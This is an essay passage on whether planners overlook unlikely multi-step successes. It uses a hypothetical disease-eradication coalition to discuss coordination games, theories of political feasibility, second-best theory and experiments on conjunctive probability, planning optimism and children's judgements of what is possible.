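### How neglect can fulfil itself

So far each organisation has taken the others' chances of success as given. But those chances depend partly on whether the others join, and they are making the same decision. Suppose that each of the four organisations must pay 5 units to join the campaign and gains 100 units from eradication. The chance of joint success is 21% if all four join and zero if any of them stays out.

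If all four join, each can expect to gain 0.21 × 100 − 5 = 16 units, so the campaign is a good bet for everyone. But the laboratory has to decide without knowing what the others will do. If it thinks the other three will all join with probability *r*, its expected gain from joining is 21*r* − 5, which is positive only if *r* is above about 24%.

That condition is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because three separate organisations have to join. If their decisions are independent, the laboratory must believe that each has about a 62% chance of joining.

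| Each organisation's estimate that any given other will join | Chance that all three others join | Expected gain from joining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | −0.5 | None joins |
| 70% | 34% | +2.2 | All join |
| 100% | 100% | +16 | All join |

At 60%, all four organisations stay out, even though each thinks the others will probably join. At 70%, all four join and there is a full campaign, although nothing about the disease or the vaccine has changed. Both estimates were wrong, since either none of the organisations joined or all of them did. But the organisations that stayed out will see that nobody joined, and they may well conclude that they should have been even more pessimistic.

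This differs from free riding, in which people stay out because they hope to benefit from others' work. Here nobody can benefit without joining. Each organisation wants to join if the others do, and stays out only because it doubts they will. Kremer finds something similar in education. When employers can't observe skill perfectly, skilled workers sometimes end up with less skilled colleagues, so one person's schooling pays better when others are well schooled too. If this effect is strong enough, the model has more than one stable outcome, and a country can get stuck in the poor one.

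Underestimating the chance of joint success makes the game harder. An analyst who ignored the common cause would put that chance at 6.25% instead of 21%. Each organisation would then need to be 80% sure that all three others will join, or about 93% sure of each one. Adding organisations also makes the game harder. If ten had to join, with the estimate at 21% and everything else unchanged, each would need to be about 85% sure of every other.

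The game shows only that neglect *can* be self-fulfilling. How often this happens depends on whether people misjudge what others would support, which surveys can measure. The game also leaves out conversation. The laboratory could call the donors, who in this game would have no reason to lie, because the laboratory's contribution is useless to them unless they join too. Real donors might exaggerate their commitment to get a vaccine they could use elsewhere. But if a conversation could solve the problem, people lose a lot by being too embarrassed to start one. Conditional commitments, in which each organisation pays only if the others do, might solve it even where trust is low.

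### Cannot and will not

An organisation that stays out of this game might explain that eradication is not feasible. Whether this is true depends on whose options one considers. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, defines feasibility more exactly, both as a yes-or-no matter and as a matter of degree. In the first sense, an outcome is feasible if somebody has an available action with any chance of bringing it about. In the second, feasibility is again the chance of success if someone tries, where trying means taking the best action available.

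Hard constraints, such as the laws of nature or the absolute limit of a budget, rule out an action or outcome, while soft constraints, such as a country's culture or political institutions, only make success less likely. Lawford-Smith's treatment of motivation is the most useful part for the coalition. On her account, an agent's own reluctance does not count against feasibility, but other people's reluctance does, because it is part of the situation in which the agent acts.

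In the game, the laboratory's best action is to join. If it thinks each of the others has a 60% chance of joining, the feasibility of eradication *for the laboratory* is 0.6³ × 0.21, or about 4.5%. If it is sure that one of them will stay out, the figure is zero. For the coalition as a whole, it is 21%. Each organisation can therefore truthfully report that eradication is hardly feasible for it, even though a body that could commit all four would have much better odds.

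Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has some way of making decisions together. In her example, a fruit-pickers' union could pick all the grapes in a vineyard before they go bad, but the same number of strangers, only one of them willing, could not. If the coalition is four organisations that happen to want the same thing, there may be no agent for whom the 21% is the right answer. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, thinks this leaves out something important, because many political questions depend on whether a disunited collection of people could become a group that acts together. Even if every member can do her part, he argues, they may not be able to work together in the way the task requires. A success scenario for the coalition would have to cover how the organisations could work together, as well as the vaccine and the truce.

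David Estlund has written the fullest defence of the distinction between what people can't do and what they won't do. *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund 2020) gives the simplest example, which is that he won't dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he easily could. The fact that he never does it doesn't show that he can't. A harder case is Bill, who is so selfish that he can't bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish. *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund 2011) proposes a test for such cases, under which a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. Bill passes this test, so his selfishness doesn't excuse him. Estlund thinks it wouldn't excuse anyone even if everyone were like Bill.

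Southwood describes a counterexample to accounts of this type. Suppose the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish. He could easily save a drowning person if he tried, but the harmless jellyfish in the water make him incapable of trying. Many people would deny that the rescue is feasible for him. The philosopher David Wiens has also challenged the claim that people are sometimes able to do what they can't bring themselves to do, and Estlund (2015) defends it in *Reply to Wiens*.

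The coalition can leave this dispute open for most purposes. A donor government that hesitates over twenty years of payments doesn't have a phobia, but it may have a parliament that would vote the money down. That is a soft constraint on the finance minister, though for the parliament it is perhaps only unwillingness.

Estlund's argument supports ambitious plans less than it may seem to. He defends theories of what justice requires, which can be true even if nobody ever complies. He accepts that a proposal for actual institutions is worthless if it ignores how people will behave. A planner can use his point that "they won't" does not show "they can't", but she still has to estimate whether they will.

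### Whether to assume good luck

If a plan needs several unlikely successes, a person working on one of them has to assume in some sense that the others will happen. Two writers on AI risk disagreed in 2022 about whether this is wise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the critic of staged estimates, argued that humanity would very probably not survive the arrival of advanced AI, and that people should try to "die with dignity", by which he meant working to improve the odds without deceiving themselves about them. He warned against assuming that an unwelcome fact is false on the grounds that everyone is doomed if it is true. In his experience, people make one comfortable but improbable assumption after another, and are soon planning for a world that is nothing like the real one. A plan that rests on one assumption with a 20% chance of being true applies in a fifth of possible futures, but a plan that rests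 on five such independent assumptions applies in only about one in three thousand. He also thought that such schemes usually do harm and take resources from work that would help in a wider range of futures. In his view, if the world survives, it will probably be because sane, well-prepared people were there to use an unexpected piece of luck.

Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted most of this for the sake of argument but found the slogan depressing. He proposed an alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a player who is losing badly should work out which cards could still win her the game, called her "outs", and play as though one of them will come up, even if it probably won't. Ladish wrote that "any viable success plan will involve several things that all need to go right". He thought it was reasonable to work on one of these things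 even while believing that the others are unlikely. He distinguished this from assuming something improbable because it is comforting, since the planner assumes only what has to be true for anyone to succeed.

The formula for improving one step supports Ladish's position on choosing between designs, but it also shows the danger of applying that position to spending. When the laboratory chooses between two designs for a vaccine that matters only if the whole campaign works, it should choose the one that would do best if the other three steps succeed, whether or not it believes they will. But when it decides how much to spend, it must multiply by the chance that they succeed, which is 26% in the example with the common cause. Otherwise, it will overestimate the value of its work almost fourfold. Yudkowsky's warning is mainly about people who make an assumption to guide their design and then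 forget that it was an assumption.

The two also differ over how to stay motivated. Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, where the odds are p / (1 − p). On this scale, going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. This makes small improvements visible to someone who would otherwise see her chances go "from 0% to 0%". But the scale is poor for choosing between gambles. For example, a safe project might reliably raise the chance of survival from 1% to 2%, while a risky one is equally likely to raise it to 10% or lower it to 0.1%. The risky project gives an overall survival chance of about 5%, so it is better for anyone who wants to survive. On average, however, it barely improves the logarithm of the odds, while the safe project roughly doubles the odds. A reader of Ladish's post made the related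 complaint that playing to one's outs may fit standard decision theory better than the log-odds scale does.

Other readers of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* raised more serious problems for Ladish. Magic players know which cards are in their decks, but people facing an unprecedented problem don't know all the ways to solve it. Someone who plays to the outs she can think of may unknowingly ruin others. Suppose the coalition's known route has a 2% chance and routes nobody has thought of have a combined chance of 5%. A drastic measure that doubled the known route's chance but halved that of the unknown ones would lower the total from about 7% to about 6.5%, yet it would look like a great success to the people who took it. Ladish replied that finding outs may be most of the work, and that he did not know of any himself. One reader thought the slogan should be dropped if the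 advice amounts to learning more about the situation.

Another objection is that the advice does not work for large numbers of people. One reader expected that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would do "random stuff that is often at cross-purposes". Another pointed out that a plan built on one assumption can damage everyone's prospects if the assumption is false, and that this is worse when people commit to different plans. The coalition could easily have this problem. The negotiators might privately assume that the heat-proof vaccine will fail, so they bargain for refrigerated depots in the war zone and give up the right of mobile teams to travel. Meanwhile, the laboratory might assume that nobody will ever get permission for depots, and design a vaccine for mobile teams to carry. Each group would have made a reasonable guess about its own outs, but the truce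 would forbid the mobile teams that the vaccine needs.

This last objection is the strongest, but it applies only to private success scenarios. If the laboratory and the negotiators had written one together, they would have found the conflict.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about psychology. Ladish thought that too few people were trying to make good plans, and reported that a leading researcher had lost motivation after hearing so often that every plan would fail. His critics feared that hopeful slogans would encourage reckless schemes, and one added that a few people are enough to do great damage. Both sides offered only anecdotes. Ladish was unsure how large the effect on motivation was, and said only that his framing worked for him and people like him.

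### When part of a plan is worse than none

The game assumed that each organisation loses only its 5 units if the campaign fails, but some failures are worse. Suppose the campaign suppresses the disease for fifteen years and then the money runs out. By then a generation has grown up without exposure to the disease and the vaccine's protection has worn off, so the returning disease kills more people than it would have without the campaign. In the game, the whole expected gain of 16 units would be lost if a failed campaign did more than about 20 units of extra damage to each organisation.

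Economists know a general version of this problem as the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. An ideal market has to satisfy several conditions at once. According to *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if a market violates two or more of these conditions, removing one violation won't necessarily help, and adding another might even be better. This challenged the natural assumption that satisfying more of the conditions is always an improvement. A textbook example is a monopolist whose factory pollutes a river. Breaking up a monopoly is normally a good idea, but here it could increase the pollution, because competing firms would produce more than the monopolist does.

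Estlund links this theory to everyday values, which often depend on things being combined. Steak sauce, for example, is good with steak and not much use without it. In another of his examples, a patient will die, though not painfully, unless one surgeon, Slice, cuts him open and another, Patch, stitches him up. If Slice operates and nobody stitches, the patient dies in agony. Both surgeons intend to go golfing whatever the other does. Slice is right not to cut because Patch will be away, and Patch has nothing to stitch because Slice won't cut. The patient dies, and it is hard to say which surgeon had a duty to act differently. Estlund answers that the requirement applies to the pair of actions and not to either surgeon separately. This is a moral version of the coalition's problem, in which nobody is responsible for joint success either.

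A single organisation can face the same difficulty over time. Estlund discusses a professor who ought to accept a book review and write it, but won't write it if he accepts. It may then be better for him to refuse. Likewise, donors who would stop paying in year fifteen might do less harm by never starting. Even though the first fourteen years look the same, the best plan for donors who will keep their promise can be a bad one for donors who won't, so the board can't choose a plan by asking what would be ideal.

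*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* criticizes the theory as useful for blackboard demonstrations but no help with actual public issues. This is partly fair, because the theory doesn't establish that partial success usually does harm, and it can't identify the cases where it does. In the eradication example, working surveillance would save lives with or without the other steps. But the theory does show that completing three steps out of four isn't necessarily three quarters as good as completing all four. Four steps that can each succeed or fail have sixteen possible combinations, of which fourteen are partial successes. A planner could check which of these fourteen would leave people worse off than no campaign at all.

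### Preparations that pay without joint success

The same exercise separates preparations that are useful in many scenarios from those that are useful only if everything works.

| Preparation | If all four steps succeed | If at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training epidemiologists | Needed for surveillance | Helps against other diseases |
| Developing the heat-proof vaccine | Needed everywhere | Saves lives wherever vaccinators can go |
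| Finding out whether animals carry the disease | Confirms that eradication is possible | May save the cost of a hopeless campaign |
| Working out how to reduce the campaign safely if money runs out | Not needed | Prevents some of the harm of a partial success |
| Agreeing which nurses will enter the war zone under the truce | Essential | Little use without a truce or a vaccine |
| Planning how to confirm the last case | Essential | No use |

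General preparations are safer than dedicated ones, and usually better when joint success is very unlikely. Suppose the coalition can choose either general training, worth 5 units whatever happens, or a dedicated preparation, worth 30 units if all four steps succeed and nothing otherwise. The dedicated preparation is better only if the chance of joint success is above one in six, so the coalition should choose the training at 6% and the dedicated preparation at 21%. Planners who underestimate that chance will therefore do too much general work, even if they reason perfectly from their estimate.

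Timing can matter more than the estimate. If the dedicated preparation requires 4 units and only a few months, the coalition should wait until the first two steps have succeeded. In the example with the common cause, there is a 34% chance that both do, which would raise the chance of joint success to about 60%. Waiting means the coalition spends the 4 units only about a third of the time, which raises the expected net value from about 2 units to about 5. This is a good reason to put off deciding how to confirm the last case, but it doesn't apply to a preparation that takes ten years, such as recruiting and training nurses whom both armies will trust. The coalition has to begin that work while joint success still looks unlikely, or it will not be ready when the truce comes.

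## Experiments in which people overrate plans with many steps

The coalition needs a reasonable idea of its chances to time its preparations well. Proponents of the claim think planners underestimate those chances. In most laboratory experiments on events with several parts, people have instead overestimated the chance that everything will go right.

### Bets that need several lucky draws

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, offered people choices between gambles. One gamble paid if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time, from a bag that was 90% red. The chance of seven reds is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, yet most people preferred this gamble to the 50% one. A third gamble allowed seven draws from a bag that was 10% red and paid if at least one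 marble was red. The chance of winning was about 52%, but most people preferred the 50% gamble.

The usual explanation is anchoring: people start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. When they estimate the chance of succeeding on all seven draws at 90% each, they start from 90% and don't come down far enough. When they estimate the chance of succeeding at least once in seven draws at 10% each, they don't go up far enough from 10%. The same thing happens in mental arithmetic. High school students who had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, while those who saw the numbers in descending order gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320.

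When every step of a plan is necessary, succeeding is like getting seven reds in a row, and failing is like getting at least one red in the other gamble. Someone who anchors on the chance of each step will therefore overestimate the plan's chance of success and underestimate its chance of failure.

Bar-Hillel's gambles differed by only two percentage points, so they show the direction of the error better than its size. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, found that the error can be large. He showed volunteers three spinners, each partly black, and asked for the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. If each spinner is an eighth black, that chance is about 0.2%. For sets with this probability, the average answer was at least five times too high even among the participants who best understood the task. The chance of all three events can't exceed the chance of the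 least likely one, but only 22.3% of participants gave answers consistent with this rule on all twelve sets.

He told some participants to imagine winning $100 if all three arrows landed on black. Their estimates were no higher than the other participants', so wishful thinking does not seem to explain the error. *Regulatory Focus and the probability estimates* proposes that motivation can still affect such judgements. If Fischhoff is right, people should overrate an unlikely chain of accidents in the same way as an unlikely chain of successes. One of his examples is a nuclear plant in which a faulty valve goes unnoticed, an emergency requires the valve, and the backup is out of service.

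### When a story connects the steps

A plan usually has a plot, unlike the marbles and spinners in the earlier experiments. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of a plot on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations that year. The second event can't be likelier than the first, because it includes the first. But the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first group.

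They also gave a higher probability to the more detailed of two oil scenarios. They put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. In a parallel experiment with 245 students, the estimated probability was 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than a thousand people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

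Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, which means judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. A common objection is that people misread the question. If a questionnaire lists "has had a heart attack" next to "has had a heart attack and is over 55", a reader might take the first to mean a man of 55 or younger. Such a misreading can't explain the forecasters' answers, since each of them saw only one version.

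In the heart attack question, students made the error more often when one fact could help to explain the other. When both facts concerned the same man, 58% of 115 students thought the combination more probable than the heart attack alone. When one man had the heart attack and an unrelated man was over 55, so that the age could not help to explain the heart attack, the figure fell to 29% of 90 students.

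Tversky and Kahneman concluded that using scenarios to estimate probabilities can be highly misleading. A plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps makes a convincing story. Its failure may be just as probable, but it can happen in many unlikely ways, none of which is convincing alone. But they thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, which is close to what proponents of success scenarios want from them.

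This is a serious warning to the coalition, but it also applies to failure scenarios. The stories that gained credibility in these experiments were about a flood, an invasion and an oil shock. In the same way, each added causal link makes a story more convincing but less probable, as when an election leads to aid cuts, the cuts close rural clinics and the closures hide an outbreak.

The comparison also doesn't show which group of forecasters was wrong. The invasion story may have led one group to estimate too high, or the other group may have estimated too low because they hadn't thought of Poland. A board member who estimates the chance of eradication without any account of how it could happen may be making the second mistake. If so, a success scenario would improve her estimate by showing her a route she had overlooked.

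### What people do instead of multiplying

Psychologists disagree about how people arrive at these numbers. One candidate is a weighted average, in which the less likely event gets more weight:

estimate = β × (lower probability) + (1 − β) × (higher probability)

β is between 0.5 and 1, and earlier research suggests a value of about 0.8. If the vaccine has a 50% chance of success and surveillance has an independent 80% chance, the chance that both succeed is 40%. With β at 0.8, the weighted average gives 56%.

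Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested this weighted-average model against multiplication. In their first experiment, 29 students watched draws from five boxes of marbles, then estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once, with a bonus for accuracy. Their estimates for the pairs averaged 18 percentage points too high. After watching as many draws again, they ranked the pairs more accurately, but their estimates were still 17 points too high. Learning more about each box did not correct their mistake in combining the probabilities. Of the 19 students whose first-round answers were consistent enough to analyse, the weighted average described 14 better than multiplication did.

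In their second experiment, they tried to reduce the overestimates by letting 20 of the 41 students see their own estimates for the single boxes while judging the pairs. The others had to remember their estimates. The average overestimate was 20 points for those relying on memory and 8 points for those who could see their numbers. Even with this help, the weighted average described half of the students better than multiplication did. Some of them broke the rules of probability on more than nine pairs in ten.

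Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, argue that people basically reason correctly but make random errors. In their model, someone who judges an event's probability recalls a sample of past episodes and counts how many contain the event. She has a small chance, *d*, of misreading each episode. If the true probability is P, she counts a share (1 − d)P correctly and a share d(1 − P) by mistake, so her average estimate is:

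(1 − 2d) × P + d

This pulls every estimate towards 50%. A combination of several events is usually improbable, so the errors tend to raise its estimate. The next table compares the two models for two independent steps, with an invented error rate of 10%.

| Chances of the two steps | Correct chance of both | Weighted average | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 81% | 90% | 75% |
| 80% and 50% | 40% | 56% | 42% |
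| 90% and 10% | 9% | 26% | 17% |
| 10% and 10% | 1% | 10% | 11% |

The models make different predictions about plans that will probably work, which people should underrate if their errors are random. But each model predicts that people greatly overrate improbable combinations. This counts against the claim that plans needing several unprecedented successes get neglected, since such plans are usually improbable.

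Neither model fits all the evidence. A weighted average is never below the lower of the two probabilities, so the weighted-average model predicts that people commit the conjunction fallacy at least half the time, even after allowing for random error, as Costello and Watts point out. But for some pairs of unlikely events, only about 10% of people commit it. Costello and Watts's own original model predicted a rate of at most 50%, but some questions produce rates above 80%, so they extended the model to explain these.

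Nilsson and colleagues found evidence against the random-error account. If random errors caused the fallacy, people who gave erratic answers should commit it more often. In their first experiment, how erratic people's answers were was practically uncorrelated with how often they committed the fallacy. In the second, the six students who committed it most often also gave the most consistent answers. The samples are small, but such consistent mistakes seem more likely to come from following a rule than from random error.

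An older result is hard to explain by averaging. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner whose best mile that season had taken just over four minutes. Almost half thought he was more likely to run a fast second half *and* finish in under four minutes than to do either one. The average of two numbers can't be higher than both. People may use different methods for different questions, as Beyth-Marom suggests in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (1981). She found several strategies, all of which led to overestimates.

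*An account of subjective probability judgement for joint events* (Fisk, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) proposes another method, in which most people start from the less likely event and move up or down from there almost at random, while the more likely event plays no obvious part. The paper gives the example of a boy who hosts football games after school for two friends. One friend comes 85% of the time and the other 20%, so the boy learns that the chance of a game depends mostly on the second. If board members judge the eradication campaign in this way, their verdicts will depend on the step they each find least likely. A diplomat and an epidemiologist could then both call the plan unlikely for different reasons, and evidence that persuaded one would do little to persuade the other.

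### Imagining an outcome

Earlier experiments had found that people think an event more likely after they explain how it could happen. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, suspected that merely imagining it might be enough, because an event people have already pictured comes to mind more easily. In the first of his two experiments, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election. According to *OpenJDM's The Availability Heuristic*, an online psychology reference, imagining an event was enough to make it seem more likely.

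Critics can cite this result to argue that writing a success scenario will make the coalition more confident even if the scenario contains no new information. Proponents can reply that people who have spent years imagining failure have already lowered their own estimates in the same way. The experiment doesn't show which group is closer to the truth, but it suggests that the coalition should be suspicious of any change in its estimate that follows a vivid story, unless somebody can name a fact or a route that the story revealed.

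Carroll's participants had an easy task, because everyone knows what it looks like when a candidate wins an election, and one of the two was almost certain to win. A truce between two particular armies is harder to picture. If people judge an event more likely because it is easy to imagine, then trying and failing to picture the truce could make it seem less likely. This is speculation, but it would help explain how people who overrate ordinary plans could still dismiss strange ones.

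### Predicting one's own deadlines

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found it for a variety of academic and non-academic tasks. People predicted by thinking through a plan for the task, and gave little weight to their experience with earlier tasks. They also explained past experiences in ways that made them seem irrelevant. A student whose last essay was late because her computer broke may see no reason to expect a delay this time. But something else can go wrong, and her record of late essays includes delays of every kind.

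Thinking about failure does not easily correct this. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) starts from the observation that people's plans for completing a task usually resemble best-case scenarios. It reports that participants who were asked to describe a more pessimistic course of events disregarded it when making predictions. So even if the coalition's analysts write many failure scenarios, this doesn't prove that the scenarios affect the schedule, and the analysts could still promise the vaccine by year four.

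Incentives can make the optimism worse. People who expect a tax refund have a reason to file early, and they are more optimistic about when they will finish. People also tend to be more confident when an event is further away. Students about to take a test were less confident than students whose test was four weeks away. An eradication campaign with a twenty-year schedule and large rewards for early success has both problems.

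These experiments are direct evidence against the claim that people neglect success scenarios, at least for ordinary tasks, because participants thought about success unprompted. But success is easier to imagine for a student planning an essay, who already knows how to write one, than for the coalition, where nobody knows how to keep vaccinators safe between two armies for nine years.

Buehler and colleagues also found that people did not underestimate how long *other* people's tasks would take. This suggests that the coalition's own laboratory may be too optimistic about the vaccine while outside reviewers are not. Critics who call a large plan unrealistic are often outsiders, so findings about people's own deadlines are weak evidence of whether those critics are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

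### Long lists of failures

The research so far mostly suggests that people underrate failure, but other research suggests that they may overrate it when someone lists the ways it could happen. When people judge the probability of each part of an event separately, their answers often add up to more than the probability they give the whole event, which psychologists call subadditivity. According to support theory, this happens because people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so a description that mentions more possibilities tends to get a higher probability.

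The random-error model of Costello and Watts predicts subadditivity as well. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the campaign runs out of money, and the chance of misreading a remembered episode is 5%. Someone who judges this failure as a whole will on average give it:

0.9 × 0.30 + 0.05 = 32%

Now suppose it is divided into six causes, such as an election, a recession and a corruption scandal, each with a 5% chance. If no two of them can happen together, the total is still 30%. But the average estimate for each is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 9.5%, and six of these add up to 57%. The errors raise each small probability a little, so a longer list of causes raises the total more.

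This appears to conflict with Bar-Hillel's finding that people underestimate the chance of at least one success in several tries, but the questions differed. Fischhoff asked participants for the chance that at least one of twelve sets of spinners would come up all black, and their answers were lower than their own estimates for the individual sets implied. People can therefore overrate each item on a list and still underrate the chance that at least one of them happens.

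None of these experiments studied a field's writings, so applying them to a field that lists many ways to fail and few ways to succeed requires inference. If readers consider the failures one at a time and let their worry accumulate, a longer list should make failure seem more likely. For example, an expedition can look extremely dangerous once someone has vividly described every difficulty it is not equipped for, however rare those difficulties are. If readers instead form one overall impression of the chance that something goes wrong, they may still be too optimistic, and padding the list with far-fetched failures might even make the whole danger seem less credible.

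Readers given a list of different routes to eradication could likewise overestimate the chance of success if they consider the routes one at a time. This effect does not raise estimates for a single success scenario, because its steps are not alternatives.

### From marbles to eradication

Most of these tasks are very unlike the coalition's. The marble and spinner experiments used independent events with fixed odds, which participants could work out from what they saw. In the planning fallacy experiments, people mainly predicted when they would finish their own work, much of it familiar, rather than whether anyone could do it at all. The students and forecasters who judged how likely floods and diplomatic crises were had no part in trying to bring them about.

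A goal's novelty alone probably doesn't remove the bias. Beyth-Marom found overestimates for both unique and repeated events, and Costello and Watts cite experiments in which people often committed the conjunction fallacy when betting on unique future events. But these researchers hardly ever asked people to judge a goal that no group has reached and that many organisations would have to pursue together.

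The experiments also do not show whether people judge the individual steps correctly, because the researchers usually supplied the odds or let participants learn them. This matters a great deal for an unprecedented goal. Suppose the campaign's chance of joint success is 21%, as in the example of the friendly and hostile worlds, where each step has a 50% chance on its own. A sceptical board member thinks each step has only a 10% chance. If she treated the steps as independent and multiplied correctly, she would get 0.01%. Instead she averages them, as many experimental participants seem to do, and gets 10%. Her estimate is a thousand times what she would get by multiplying, but less than half the campaign's true chance.

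## Experiments in which good outcomes are judged impossible or naive

Nobody can tell the coalition's board the odds of a truce between two particular armies, so its members have to judge that step for themselves. They could make errors that no experiment with marbles would reveal. Research on how people react to strange events and how they picture the future of large groups gives the claim about neglect some support, but much of it comes from small children or from people listing their hopes and worries for a few minutes.

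### Onion juice and pet zebras

Shtulman and Carey (2007), in *Improbable or impossible*, asked 48 children aged 4 to 8 and 16 adults whether various events could happen in real life. Some events were ordinary, like eating an apple, some were impossible, like walking through a brick wall, and some were merely strange, like drinking onion juice or growing a beard down to one's toes. The children agreed with the adults about the ordinary and impossible events. But the 4- to 6-year-olds mostly said that the strange events could not happen, and even the 8-year-olds accepted them much less often than adults did. Three more experiments, using other ways of asking, confirmed the result for preschoolers.

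Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026), in their review *Denying the possible*, cite more than a dozen replications of this finding by different groups, including some with children in China and Iran. Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, also asked 4- to 7-year-olds whether anyone had *ever* done such things, and the children mostly said no. They seem to answer "could it happen?" much as they answer "has it happened?". Anyone who reasons this way will judge every unprecedented achievement impossible, because it hasn't happened before.

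The children do generally understand that someone could draw a red marble from a bag if they see that it holds one red marble and ten blue ones. According to Goulding and colleagues, this may be partly because the child can see every possible outcome and doesn't have to think of any herself. With onion juice, she has to work out where the juice would come from. The coalition's truce is more like the onion juice. The experiments in which people overrated combinations of events mostly used marbles and spinners, where the possible outcomes were visible.

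Children may also know more than their answers suggest. Stahl and Feigenson (2024), in *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, compared what 335 two- and three-year-olds learned after nearly identical events, and concluded that even children this young distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. Older children and adults take longer to judge strange events than impossible ones, so a person who answers "no" can have hesitated first.

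### Adults in a hurry

Adults judge onion juice and pet zebras possible almost as readily as washing a car. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) made some adults answer quickly to find out whether their first reaction is more restrictive. In one scenario, described in the researchers' blog post *Morality constrains what we implicitly* (2017), a man called Josh is driving to the airport when his car breaks down. Participants said whether it was possible for him to hail a taxi, fix the car by banging on it, or teleport to the airport. Inside Science reports that some people had time to think and others had 1.5 seconds. Both groups generally called ordinary actions possible and teleporting impossible. But the hurried group often said that morally dubious actions, such as sneaking onto public transport, were impossible.

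Goulding and colleagues note that time pressure made adults more likely to call *immoral* actions impossible, but had no such effect on improbable ones. This is evidence against the idea that adults dismiss unlikely events when they don't stop to think.

The result could still matter for some plans. Suppose the only truce on offer requires an amnesty for a general who shelled hospitals. A board member might leave this option out of her thinking without estimating its chances. A later study, *The moral landscape of war*, used the same method with wartime scenarios. The effect depended on how immoral the action was, so answers about torturing a child differed from answers about killing a person, but the wartime setting did not change answers in the way the researchers had expected. The effect appears in people who have a second and a half to answer, so it may not apply to a board that has months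 to consider an amnesty.

A better reason to suspect adults is that they also rely on precedent. The more similar they think an event is to things that have already happened, the more likely they are to judge it possible. For example, most people agree that someone could live to 120 but not to 200. Few know of any biological fact that rules out 200, but they have probably heard of people who lived a little past 100, and 200 is too far from that.

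This is a correlation, and judging what is possible by its similarity to past events need not be a mistake. Similarity is often good evidence, and people who ignored it spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. But relying on it also led people to deny confidently that radio signals could cross an ocean or that a flying machine could leave the ground. The board member who calls a twenty-year funding promise unrealistic because she has never seen one is applying the same rule. These experiments don't show whether that rule is too strict for adults on average.

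### What makes strange events acceptable

Attempts to change children's minds about what is possible suggest that a success scenario may not be enough to persuade people. When researchers asked 6- and 7-year-olds how someone could come to have a pet peacock, some answered that the owner might have bought it at a pet shop, but the children still overwhelmingly denied that such things could happen. This is evidence against the theory that children call an event impossible when they try and fail to think of circumstances that would bring it about. If that theory were right, a step-by-step account should have been enough to convince them.

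For *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events when they are similar to a known event*, Goulding and Friedman told 120 children aged 4 to 6 either ordinary or improbable facts, then asked whether a related improbable event was possible. In research of this kind, children are more likely to believe that someone could have a pet zebra after hearing about someone with a pet elephant.

Children are most likely to accept that a strange event is possible when they are given both a precedent and an explanation. In one experiment, children learned how a juicer works and then said whether a person could drink cauliflower juice. The explanation made them more likely to say yes when its example was pickle juice, but not when it was apple juice. Naming someone who could do the thing on purpose also helps. For example, children find onion juice more believable for a chef than for a sailor.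 But no method has made children accept strange events as often as ordinary ones. In recent work with 5- to 8-year-olds, setting events in the future made impossible ones seem more possible but didn't change judgements of improbable ones.

If adults are at all like the children in these experiments, a scenario that only explains how the ceasefire could come about may persuade few readers. A scenario that also describes a comparable truce and identifies the officials who would negotiate this one has a better chance. But this is a guess, because the children were judging single events and the board consists of professionals judging a campaign. Board members who call something "unrealistic" also rarely mean that it is impossible in the sense a four-year-old does.

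### Hopes for oneself, worries for one's country

Other experiments concern adults and the future of whole nations, which is closer to the scale of the coalition's goal. *Staying positive in a dystopian future* (Shrikanth, Szpunar and Szpunar, 2018) reports five experiments with 691 people, mostly in the United States, with one Canadian sample. Participants had one minute to list as many things as they could that excited them, and another minute for things that worried them. They did this for their own future and for their country's, over periods from a week to ten years. They listed more hopes than worries for themselves and more worries than hopes for their country.

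Other researchers have found the same pessimism about the nation in France, Turkey and Britain. The British study, *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation*, also found that people's outlook for themselves was only weakly related to their outlook for the country.

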